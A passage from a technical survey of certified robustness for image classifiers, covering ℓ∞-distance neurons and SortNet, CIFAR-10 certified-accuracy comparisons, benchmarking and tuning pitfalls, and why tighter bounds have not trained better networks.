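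An earlier method, certificate regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy loss for every correctly classified image. Lai and colleagues object that a 1-Lipschitz network can't give every image a large margin. They support this by bounding how well such networks can fit arbitrary labels at a required margin. The bound weakens as that margin shrinks, so it's compatible with the network that memorised random labels.

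The logit annealing loss multiplies the loss above by (1 − p)^β, which reduces the weight of images that already have large margins. With β = 2, the factor is 0.25 for an image with p = 0.5 and 0.0025 for one with p = 0.95. On CIFAR-100, it gave a median certified radius of 0.284, compared with 0.275 for certificate regularisation and 0.258 for cross-entropy. The radii also varied less between images than with certificate regularisation.

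On CIFAR-10, the benefit of logit annealing depended on the radius and the training data. With only the original 50,000 images, it raised the larger BRO network's certified accuracy by 0.4 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 0.5 points at 108/255, as expected from a loss that puts less weight on increasing margins that are already large. When Lai and colleagues added images from a diffusion model and tested the loss on LiResNet, certified accuracy did not change at 36/255 and rose by 1.1 points at 108/255.

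## Networks built on the ℓ∞ distance

SortNet has the highest deterministic certified accuracy found at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Like the ℓ2 networks just described, it is 1-Lipschitz by construction and needs only one forward pass to certify an image. But it limits the change in the ℓ∞ norm, which requires a different kind of neuron.

An affine layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1. Stacking such layers with ReLU gives valid certificates, but only for very small radii. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) therefore dropped the weighted sum in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*.

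### A neuron that measures distance

An ℓ∞-distance neuron has one weight w_i for each input and a bias b. It outputs the largest difference between an input and its weight, plus the bias:

u(x) = max_i |x_i − w_i| + b = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

With inputs (0.5, 0.4), weights (0.1, 0.9) and no bias, the absolute differences are 0.4 and 0.5, so the output is the larger of the two, 0.5. The function is non-linear, so it needs no separate activation. A small output means the input is close to the weights, so the network uses the negatives of its ten final outputs as logits.

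The proof that the neuron is 1-Lipschitz takes two lines:

- By the triangle inequality, ‖x′ − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x − w‖∞ + ‖x′ − x‖∞, so u(x′) − u(x) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖∞.
- Swapping x and x′ gives the same limit for u(x) − u(x′), so |u(x′) − u(x)| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖∞.

The ℓ∞ norm of a layer's change is the largest change in any of its neurons, so a layer of 1-Lipschitz neurons is itself 1-Lipschitz, and so is a stack of such layers. This argument fails in other norms. If 5,120 neurons computed ℓ2 distances and each output changed by δ, the ℓ2 norm of the layer's change would be about 72δ.

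A perturbation of size ε can therefore move each logit by at most ε. In the worst case, the correct logit falls by ε while another rises by ε, which shrinks the difference by 2ε. This gives

certified radius = margin / 2.

Certification at 8/255 thus requires a margin of more than 16/255, or about 0.063. The ℓ2 certificate divides by √2 instead.

### Sparse gradients and the ℓp distance

The output of an ℓ∞-distance neuron depends only on the input that differs most from its corresponding weight. A small change to any other input or weight has no effect, so a neuron with 5,120 inputs passes a gradient to only one input and one weight. Gradient descent therefore makes slow progress.

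Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained with a smoother distance instead,

‖x − w‖_p = (Σ_i |x_i − w_i|^p)^(1/p),

which approaches the largest difference as p grows. Its gradient with respect to input i has size (|x_i − w_i| / ‖x − w‖_p)^(p−1). For a neuron with differences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, this gives:

| p | Distance | Gradient for 1.0 | Gradient for 0.9 | Gradient for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
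| 8 | 1.046 | 0.729 | 0.349 | 0.006 |
| 30 | 1.001 | 0.961 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| ∞ | 1.000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training starts with p = 8, so that each step updates many weights, and raises p exponentially to 1,000. The last few epochs use the exact maximum. The half-margin certificate is valid only for this final version, because at finite p, changing all 5,120 inputs by δ can change a neuron's output by more than δ. The limit is 2.9δ at p = 8 and 1.009δ at p = 1,000, and these factors multiply from layer to layer.

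Batch normalisation must also omit the division by the standard deviation, which could raise the Lipschitz constant above 1. It can still subtract the mean of each neuron's output, because this doesn't change distances.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021), a follow-up by the same group, kept the ℓ∞-distance neurons but changed the training strategy, including the loss. This raised certified accuracy at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%.

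### What affine layers cannot represent

It was unclear why such an unusual neuron should do better than affine layers with the same Lipschitz constant. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. They consider inputs made up of d values that are each 0 or 1, and labels given by a Boolean function, meaning a logical rule such as "at least one value is 1" (OR). For OR, the argument runs as follows:

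1. Any two different inputs are at an ℓ∞ distance of exactly 1, because they differ by 1 in at least one value.
2. A 1-Lipschitz classifier can therefore certify every input at radius ½. One way is to score each class by minus the distance to its nearest example. The correct class scores 0 and the other −1, so the margin is 1.
3. An affine neuron can't respond strongly to every input value. Start with all values at 0 and switch on value i alone. The neuron's output changes by at most |w_i|, so over all d choices of i the changes add up to at most 1.
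4. Later layers can't increase this total. Each neuron combines values whose changes already add up to at most 1, using absolute weights that also add up to at most 1. A 1-Lipschitz activation can't enlarge the changes either.
5. The changes in the two logits therefore add up to at most 2 over all d choices, so for at least one choice they add up to at most 2/d. The all-zero input and this one belong to different classes, and their margins together can't exceed 2/d. One of them has a margin of at most 1/d, and so a certified radius of at most 1/(2d).

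With 3,072 values, the limit on the radius is 0.00016, about 1/24 of one brightness level, although a radius of ½ is possible. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many values are 1, including AND and majority.

The result extends from classification to approximating functions. The k-th order statistic of a list is its k-th largest value, so the first is the maximum and the last is the minimum. On inputs of 0 and 1, these are OR and AND. Every order statistic is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. Yet when a network of ℓ∞-limited affine layers and one-input activations approximates an order statistic of d inputs between 0 and 1, its error is at least ½ − 1/(2d) for some input. The constant ½ has an error of at most ½, so for large d the best such network is hardly better than a constant.

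Researchers had previously blamed ReLU, which shrinks some distances. But the proof holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation, including the absolute value, so the restriction on the weights must be responsible. The larger of two values shows the problem:

max(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + |x₁ − x₂|/2.

A first layer can compute (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₁ − x₂)/2, since the absolute values of the weights in each add up to 1. The next layer would have to add two terms with a weight of 1 each, and their total of 2 exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ2 norm doesn't have this problem, so absolute values can replace MaxMin in LipNeXt.

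### How distance neurons and sorting avoid the limit

An ℓ∞-distance neuron can represent OR directly. If every weight and the bias are −1, the output for inputs between 0 and 1 is max_i |x_i + 1| − 1, which is the largest input. Starting from all zeros, switching on any one of the d inputs changes the output by 1, so the changes add up to d instead of 1.

Setting a weight to 2 instead of −1 replaces that input with its negation, and a weight of ½ makes the neuron ignore it. Any Boolean function can be written as an OR of ANDs, and an AND is the negation of an OR of negations, so two layers of distance neurons can represent any Boolean function. They can also represent any order statistic. But the construction may need a very large number of neurons. For the median, the number grows exponentially with d in a two-layer network, though a deeper network can use far fewer.

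MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs, also avoids the limit, but only in deep networks. Each sorting step can double the total change in step 4 at most, so a MaxMin network needs at least 13 layers to approximate the maximum of 3,072 values closely. Earlier ℓ∞ experiments had used no more than four layers, partly because deeper MaxMin networks are hard to train. On MNIST, one of these networks certified 79.0% of images at radius 0.1 and only 2.0% at 0.3, while the original ℓ∞-distance network certified 97.73% and 92.64%. This gap agrees with the theory, although training difficulties may account for some of it.

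### SortNet

SortNet combines both ideas. Each neuron adds its own biases to the inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum:

u(x) = v₁z₍₁₎ + v₂z₍₂₎ + … + v_d z₍d₎,

where z₍k₎ is the k-th largest of the values |x_i + b_i|, and the absolute values of the weights v_k add up to at most 1. If every input moves by at most δ, every order statistic also moves by at most δ, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives an ℓ∞-distance neuron.

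Sorting thousands of values for every neuron at every training step would take too long. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by fixing the weights at v_k = (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. With ρ = 0.3, the weights are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. During training, they drop each input with probability ρ and take the maximum of the rest. The largest value is kept with probability 0.7. The second largest becomes the maximum if it is kept and the largest is dropped, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The expected maximum therefore equals the weighted sum, with no sorting.

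For values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.7 + 0.189 + 0.0315 = 0.9205. A single draw gives 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 or, if all three inputs are dropped, 0. Each training step therefore uses a random smaller ℓ∞-distance network, similar to dropout in ordinary networks, and skips the computation for the dropped neurons.

The averages match for one neuron with given inputs, but not necessarily for a whole network, because the maximum of several averages can be lower than the average of the maxima. This mismatch affects only training. For certification, the network has no randomness and computes the sums from the ten largest values. The omitted weights add up to about six millionths when ρ = 0.3, and leaving them out can't raise the Lipschitz constant.

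Zhang and colleagues train SortNet with two loss terms. The first is cross-entropy, whose weight falls to a hundredth of its initial value during training. The second applies only to correctly classified images and equals max(0, 1 − m/θ), where m is the margin. It falls to zero once the margin reaches θ, which they set to 6ε for ε = 8/255 and 8ε for ε = 2/255. Training therefore keeps widening margins well beyond the 2ε that certification needs.

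The CIFAR-10 network has six fully connected layers, with 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer. A variant replaces the final layer with a small ordinary two-layer network. Since each SortNet feature can change by at most ε, IBP can start from a box of radius ε around the features and bound the logits. The certificate remains sound, although the whole network is no longer 1-Lipschitz.

Sorting itself probably doesn't explain the record at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues report 40.39% certified accuracy, but that is the best of eight runs, and the median of 40.08% is almost identical to the 40.06% of the earlier network, which used only the maximum. Sorting helps a great deal under their own training procedure, where the best values of ρ often beat ρ = 0 by more than five points, but at 8/255 a different procedure achieved nearly the same accuracy without it. At 2/255, SortNet's median without the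 ordinary layers was 56.22%, compared with 54.12% for the earlier network.

### What the theorem does not show about CIFAR-10

The theorem concerns specially constructed datasets, which CIFAR-10 may not resemble, so it sets no upper limit on certified accuracy for photographs. The limit of 1/(2d) is exact, because some network of limited affine layers reaches it. Such a network can certify an OR of up to 15 values at 8/255, or up to 63 at 2/255, if each value switches fully between 0 and 1. It is an open question whether recognising a cat or a lorry requires rules over more values than that.

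The theorem also does not apply to the ReLU networks of the earlier sections, whose layers have no such limit on the weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result probably does not apply to networks with more careful bounds. The theorem can help explain why SortNet does better than other ℓ∞-Lipschitz networks, but not why it does better than networks trained with IBP.

Gradient descent may not find a function even when the network can represent it. The original ℓ∞-distance network could already represent every order statistic, yet a new training strategy raised its certified accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

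### Why the advantage appears only at the larger radius

Zhang and colleagues compared SortNet with COLT, a 2020 method that combines adversarial training with convex relaxations and verifies the result with a mixed-integer solver. At 8/255, SortNet certified 40.39% of images and COLT 27.5%. At 2/255, COLT certified more, 60.5% against 56.94% for SortNet with the ordinary layers on top. The newer ReLU networks described earlier also do better than SortNet at 2/255, with about 64%, and worse at 8/255, with about 36%.

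SortNet's weaker result at 2/255 is due to the classifier itself, not loose certificates. Its standard accuracy was 67.72%, while COLT's was 78.4%. The network had 57.83% accuracy under a PGD attack, so even a perfect verifier could add no more than 0.9 points to its certified accuracy.

One possible explanation is that SortNet's architecture constrains it to a similar degree at every radius, since its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 whether the target is 2/255 or 8/255. Training can constrain a ReLU network much less at 2/255 by putting less weight on the IBP loss. The standard accuracies are consistent with this explanation. SortNet's fell from 65.96% at 2/255 to 54.84% at 8/255, while COLT's fell from 78.4% to 51.7%.

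SortNet's lack of convolutions may also matter. A fully connected layer has to learn to detect edges separately at every position in the image, which probably lowers standard accuracy. Lower accuracy would matter most at 2/255, where the best ReLU networks certify more images than SortNet could if every one of its correct predictions were only slightly less robust. Neither explanation has direct experimental support, because SortNet and its competitors differ in architecture, loss and verifier. Training a convolutional SortNet on CIFAR-10 at both radii would help separate the two explanations.

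In 2022, Zhang and colleagues suggested that future work explore convolutional designs and learn ρ or the sorting weights instead of fixing them. Other researchers have since retrained SortNet with generated images. Research on ReLU networks has continued separately. In 2026, Melis and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art certified accuracy for AD-CERT only among ReLU networks, a category that excludes SortNet.

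## The certified accuracy reached on CIFAR-10

Without extra data, the best ℓ∞ networks described so far certify 65.08% of the test images at radius 2/255 (AD-CERT) and 40.39% at 8/255 (SortNet). In the ℓ2 norm, the largest LipNeXt network, which used extra data, certifies 81.7% at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

### Scores in the ℓ∞ norm

| Method | Architecture | Extra data | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
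|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 7-layer ReLU | no | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CC-Dist | 7-layer ReLU | no | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| MTL-IBP | 7-layer ReLU | no | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| STAPS | 7-layer ReLU | no | 77.05% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.11% |
| SABR | 7-layer ReLU | no | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| IBP | 7-layer ReLU | no | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
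| SortNet | sorting neurons | no | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

The AD-CERT scores are from Melis and colleagues. Mao and colleagues retuned IBP, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP and measured them in their benchmark. The SortNet and CC-Dist scores are the ones their designers published. Each method uses a separate network for each radius, so AD-CERT's 79.21% and 53.69% come from two different networks.

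At 2/255, the newer training losses give up to nine percentage points more certified accuracy than plain IBP. At 8/255, all six ReLU methods are within 0.73 points of each other, and SortNet is 4.55 points above the best of them. Standard accuracy is low throughout, compared with 91.27% for the same seven-layer architecture trained on the ordinary loss.

### Scores in the ℓ2 norm

| Network | Parameters | Extra data | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
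|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | no | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRO | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
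| BRO | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Here one network supplies all three certified scores in a row. Hu and colleagues compiled the figures.

Among networks trained without extra data, none has the highest certified accuracy at every radius. AOL has the highest at 108/255, but it is 9.2 points below the larger LipNeXt at 36/255 and 13.4 points below it in standard accuracy. The smaller LipNeXt beats the larger one at 72/255 and 108/255.

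The evidence that LipNeXt is a better architecture comes mainly from the rows without extra data, where the smaller LipNeXt leads the BRO network by 0.6, 2.0 and 3.4 points at the three radii with slightly fewer parameters. With extra data, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt has almost four times as many parameters as BRO but leads it by only 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 points. The record network has more than seven times as many parameters as BRO, so its lead may come more from its size than from its design.

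### Comparing the two records at ℓ∞ radius 2/255

An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 0.435, or about 111/255, to cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2/255. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at 108/255, and its certified accuracy falls by about 0.36 percentage points per 1/255 between 72/255 and 108/255. If that rate held up to 111/255, LipNeXt would certify about 55% of images against these ℓ∞ perturbations.

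At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies about ten points more than LipNeXt does after conversion, with no extra data and a far smaller network. LipNeXt's converted score is about the same as plain IBP's, although LipNeXt's standard accuracy is 13.5 points higher than AD-CERT's. Without extra data, the best converted score is below AOL's 49.0%.

The conversion puts LipNeXt at a disadvantage, because its ℓ2 certificate also covers many perturbations outside the ℓ∞ ball, such as changing a single pixel value by 108 levels. Some images without a large enough ℓ2 certificate may still be robust to every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2/255, and a verifier designed for ℓ∞ might be able to prove that they are.

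The customary radii allow no other useful comparison between the two norms.

### How much better verification could add

An image can miss certification because the network misclassifies it before any perturbation, because an attack succeeds, or because neither the attack nor the verifier settles the case. The results of Melis and colleagues for AD-CERT and of Mao and colleagues for IBP divide the test images as follows:

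| Network | Radius | Misclassified unperturbed | Correct, but an attack succeeds | Unsettled | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 20.79% | 10.82% | 3.31% | 65.08% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 32.51% | 11.39% | 0.11% | 55.99% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 46.31% | 17.00% | 0.85% | 35.84% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 51.49% | 13.03% | 0.20% | 35.28% |

A perfect verifier would raise the certified accuracy of these AD-CERT networks by at most 3.31 points at 2/255 and 0.85 points at 8/255, because it could certify only the undecided images that are truly robust. The rest of the shortfall from 100% comes from the classifiers themselves, and at 8/255 most of it is images they misclassify without any perturbation.

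Existing verifiers also give nearly the same results. Mao and colleagues ran two branch-and-bound verifiers, MN-BaB and OVAL, on the 10,000 test images. One verifier succeeded where the other failed on 15 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255. The two work on similar principles, so their similar results alone don't rule out a much stronger verifier, but the attacks limit how many more images it could certify on the same networks.

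Verification may still have more to offer, because a better verifier changes which networks are worth training, as it already has for MTL-IBP at 2/255. IBP bounds certify 0.62% of the images for the MTL-IBP network, CROWN-IBP certifies 23.31% and MN-BaB certifies 64.41%. For the network trained with plain IBP, the same three verifiers certify 54.22%, 54.57% and 55.99%. Of the three, only MN-BaB gives the MTL-IBP network the higher certified accuracy.

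The adversarially trained teachers that AD-CERT uses are an example of what a stronger verifier might make useful.

| Radius | Network | Standard | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

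If a verifier could reach a verdict on every image for the teachers, it might certify up to 7.33 points more than AD-CERT at 2/255 and up to 6.15 points more at 8/255. The students lose more standard accuracy than that, 9.46 and 19.86 points respectively. Melis and colleagues consider closing this gap between teacher and student, especially at larger radii, an important task for future work.

### The gap to empirical defences

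In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. That is about 38 percentage points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy and about 34 above SortNet's.

Certification alone doesn't explain most of this gap. AD-CERT's teacher, also an empirical defence, reaches 41.99%, about 32 points below the same record. Bartoldson and colleagues used a much larger network and a great many generated images, while the teacher is a seven-layer network trained on the original 50,000 images. AD-CERT is only about six points behind an empirical defence of its own size.

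SortNet does well by this comparison, certifying 40.39% of images, while a network that Mao and colleagues trained with ordinary PGD was only 35.93% accurate under attack. With a stronger form of adversarial training, the same architecture reached 42.48%, about two percentage points above SortNet's certified accuracy.

### Tuned baselines and smaller gains

Researchers proposing new training methods have often copied competing methods' scores from earlier papers, even when the verifier or time limit was different. They have also tended to tune the new method more carefully than the old ones. Mao and colleagues put the main methods into one software library, used the same architecture and verifier for all of them, and tuned each one.

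| Method | Published, 2/255 | Retuned, 2/255 | Published, 8/255 | Retuned, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% | 55.99% | 34.97% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.11% | 33.38% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 62.84% | 63.61% | 35.13% | 35.34% |
| STAPS | 62.98% | 64.21% | 34.65% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% | 35.44% | 35.41% |

The oldest methods gained most at 2/255. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 10.39 to 8.42 points at that radius, and from 0.47 to 0.13 points at 8/255. So the newer losses bring a real improvement at 2/255 but almost none at 8/255.

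Some of the gain came from correcting errors in batch normalisation. Several earlier programs changed its statistics more than once during a training step, or computed them from only part of a batch. Mao and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of these corrections from that of tuning, because the corrections made new settings possible. In one example on MNIST, tuning mattered more than the software. The published settings for IBP gave 93.10% originally and 93.18% in the new library, and tuning raised this to 93.80%.

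Results also vary between training runs, so three runs are too few to reliably rank methods with similar averages. At 2/255, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% over three runs, STAPS 63.96% and SABR 63.62%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points. At 8/255, the averages for IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP ranged from 34.89% to 35.32%, with standard deviations of up to 0.62 points.

AD-CERT's small lead among ReLU networks is better supported at 8/255 than at 2/255. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 35.78% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15. At 2/255, AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 0.48 points and MTL-IBP by 0.67, but they report no repeated runs. They also give two figures for AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255, 65.08% in one comparison and 65.20% in another, with the same standard accuracy.

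CC-Dist is a more serious case. De Palma reported 64.60% certified accuracy at 2/255, but Melis and colleagues obtained 59.80% when they trained it in their own setup. This 4.80-point difference is ten times AD-CERT's lead over the published figure. Their version of CC-Dist was no easier to attack than AD-CERT, with 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 68.38%, but the verifier left 10.17% of the images unresolved.

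The rerun therefore produced a network that resisted attacks well but was hard to certify. Melis and colleagues say the main remaining difference from De Palma's setup is the choice of teacher, and acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. Until someone does that tuning, the ranking of the two methods at 2/255 remains unsettled.

### Trade-off curves instead of single scores

A table of best scores also leaves out the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy, which most methods can adjust by changing a few settings. At 2/255, for example, CC-Dist has 2.34 points more standard accuracy than AD-CERT but 0.48 points less certified accuracy.

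Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare whole trade-off curves. A network belongs on a method's curve if no other network the search found is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They ran three automatic searches of 100 trials each for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, varying the learning rate, ramp-up length, training radius, attack and other settings together.

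Running branch and bound in every trial would have taken too long, so the search counted the images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify, and α,β-CROWN was run on selected networks from the resulting curves. This shortcut may miss some good networks, because a network can score 23.31% with a fast verifier and 64.41% with branch and bound, as the MTL-IBP example shows.

Even so, nearly all the published results fell below the new curves, so for each of these the search had found a network with at least as high standard and certified accuracy. At 2/255, SABR gained more than a point on both measures over earlier results. If that gain is measured from Mao and colleagues' 63.61%, SABR would certify more than 64.6%, close to AD-CERT's result. CROWN-IBP gained almost six points of standard accuracy.

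When the curves were combined, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks remained at 2/255. SABR was generally better for standard accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly better for certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined curve. IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high standard accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did better when certified accuracy was the priority. The differences were modest, and the search often failed to beat the published certified accuracies at this radius. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled for IBP-based training. Their study doesn't cover SortNet or AD-CERT.

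Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 curves unchanged, so different time limits probably explain few of the differences in scores between papers.

Researchers also commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use for the final score. Kaulen and colleagues did this too, to keep their results comparable, then repeated the search with a fifth of the training images held out for choosing settings. Every resulting curve was worse than the one tuned on the test set. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance on new images. If the final networks never trained on the held-out images, the smaller training set could also have lowered the scores, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect. But the direction is as expected, and the published ℓ∞ scores probably somewhat overestimate accuracy on new photographs.

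### Images that no network certifies

Networks trained with different certified training methods tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many networks from six such methods certified each test image, and compared the counts with those expected if the networks failed independently.

| Networks that certify the image | Images, 2/255 | Expected, 2/255 | Images, 8/255 | Expected, 8/255 |
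|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,350 | 35 | 5,206 | 766 |
| one to five | 3,339 | 9,458 | 2,526 | 9,216 |
| all six | 4,311 | 507 | 2,268 | 18 |

For more than half the test images, all six networks fail at 8/255. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image has its own level of difficulty, and that training might work better if it introduced images in order of difficulty, an approach called curriculum learning.

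Independence is easy to reject, though, because any group of classifiers will share mistakes if some photographs are blurrier or more unusual than others. These six networks also have the same architecture and training images, and all their losses use IBP, so the shared failures could reflect those choices as much as the photographs themselves. Mao and colleagues found a similar overlap between a five-layer and a seven-layer network on MNIST, which makes the exact architecture a less likely cause but does not rule out the training images or the use of IBP. Including SortNet in the count would be a stronger test, because it does not use ReLU layers throughout and its training loss does not use IBP.

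The overlap is also far from complete. Together, the six networks certify 76.5% of the images at 2/255 and 47.9% at 8/255, if an image counts when at least one network certifies it. That is about 12 points more than the best of them certifies alone. No existing classifier achieves those scores. A classifier that did so by combining the networks would have to pick a suitable one for each image without knowing the correct label, and prove that no perturbation within the radius could make it pick one that gives a different answer.

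## Why tighter bounds have not trained better networks

CROWN usually gives tighter bounds than IBP, yet the leading training methods for ReLU networks put IBP bounds into the loss. There is a natural argument for using tighter bounds instead:

1. A verifier certifies an image only if its lower bound on the margin is positive, so loose bounds leave some robust images uncertified.
2. A tighter bound brings the training loss closer to the true worst-case loss.
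3. Training on a more accurate loss should produce a network with higher certified accuracy.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) proves that if one relaxation gives tighter bounds than another on every network, then the most images it can certify on any single network is at least as high as for the looser relaxation. This holds because the tighter relaxation certifies every image that the looser one certifies on the same network, including the network where the looser one does best. The proof assumes that training finds the best network for each relaxation, which gradient descent may not do.

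### How often the loosest bound wins

Jovanović and colleagues compared IBP with four tighter relaxations. To measure tightness, they took one MNIST network trained on ordinary images, plotted the share of images each relaxation certified at each radius, and computed the area under each curve. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified them with the same one.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, radius 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
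|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Hybrid box | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The hybrid box keeps exact formulas for stable neurons and replaces each unstable one with an interval. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN-IBP here means training on the CROWN-IBP bound throughout, without the usual shift to plain IBP. On MNIST, IBP's results over ten random seeds ranged from 85.0% to 86.8%, so its lead over the three tightest relaxations is not due to chance.

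Training with IBP doesn't always give the highest certified accuracy, though. At the smaller MNIST radius of 0.1, a fully connected network certified 92.5% of images when trained with DeepZ and 89.5% with IBP. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained a five-layer CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255 and certified every version with the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB. Training on CROWN bounds gave 53.16% certified accuracy, compared with 45.36% for IBP bounds. In the retuned benchmark of Mao and colleagues, CROWN-IBP also beat IBP at 2/255 but lost to it at 8/255. The paradox therefore appears mostly at larger radii, although IBP also won by about a point at 2/255 on a very small network.

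Tightness also depends on the network. On the MNIST network trained with IBP, IBP certified 86.8% of the images and CROWN only 12.4%, the reverse of their order on an ordinary network. CROWN can be looser because of the lower line it chooses for an unstable neuron. If the pre-activation s lies between −1 and 2, CROWN uses the line z = s, which goes down to −1, while IBP's lower bound is 0 because a ReLU's output is never negative. A comparison on ordinary networks therefore doesn't show which bound will be tighter after training has adapted the weights to one of them.

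### Jumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to two properties that make a loss hard to minimise. One is discontinuity, which a network with a single adjustable weight w can illustrate. Let

y = 1 + ReLU(x + w), for x from −1 to 1.

The pre-activation lies between w − 1 and w + 1. CROWN uses the lower line z = 0 if the negative part of this range is at least as long as the positive part, and z = s otherwise. It switches at w = 0:

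| w | True minimum of y | IBP lower bound | CROWN lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose gradient ascent is used to raise the CROWN bound, starting from w = 0.01. The slope there is 1 and carries no information about the jump, so gradient ascent increases w. It must then increase w to 1 to reach a bound that was available just below zero.

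The hybrid box's bounds can jump when an unstable neuron becomes stable, because the method switches from an interval to an exact formula for that neuron. For example, the difference between two identical copies of ReLU(x + w) is always 0, but the hybrid box's lower bound falls towards −2 as w approaches 1, then jumps to 0. IBP and DeepZ have no such jumps. DeepZ's two lines have slope u/(u − l), which approaches 1 as l approaches 0, so they merge smoothly into the formula for an active neuron.

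### Sensitivity to the weights

DeepZ is continuous but still trained networks badly. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and write each output bound as a function of δ. If the pattern of stable and unstable neurons stays fixed, IBP bounds are linear in δ, while DeepZ and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials, because the slope u/(u − l) is a fraction that depends on the weights. An affine layer adds many of these fractions with different denominators, which multiplies the degrees of the polynomials.

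Sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. For IBP and the hybrid box it is 1. For DeepZ and CROWN, with M neurons in every layer and B blocks of a ReLU and an affine layer after the first such block, it is at most

2 × 3ᴮ × Mᴮ⁺¹.

A network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons has B = 2, so the limit is 18 million. High-degree functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. But the formula gives only an upper limit and does not include the size of the coefficients, so a real loss may be far smoother than one would expect from the limit.

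Lee and colleagues proposed a related explanation in 2021, that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth, meaning that its value varies more along the training path. Jovanović and colleagues object that this theory assumes a Lipschitz-continuous loss, whereas the losses for CROWN, CROWN-IBP and the hybrid box all have jumps.

### Adding jumps on purpose

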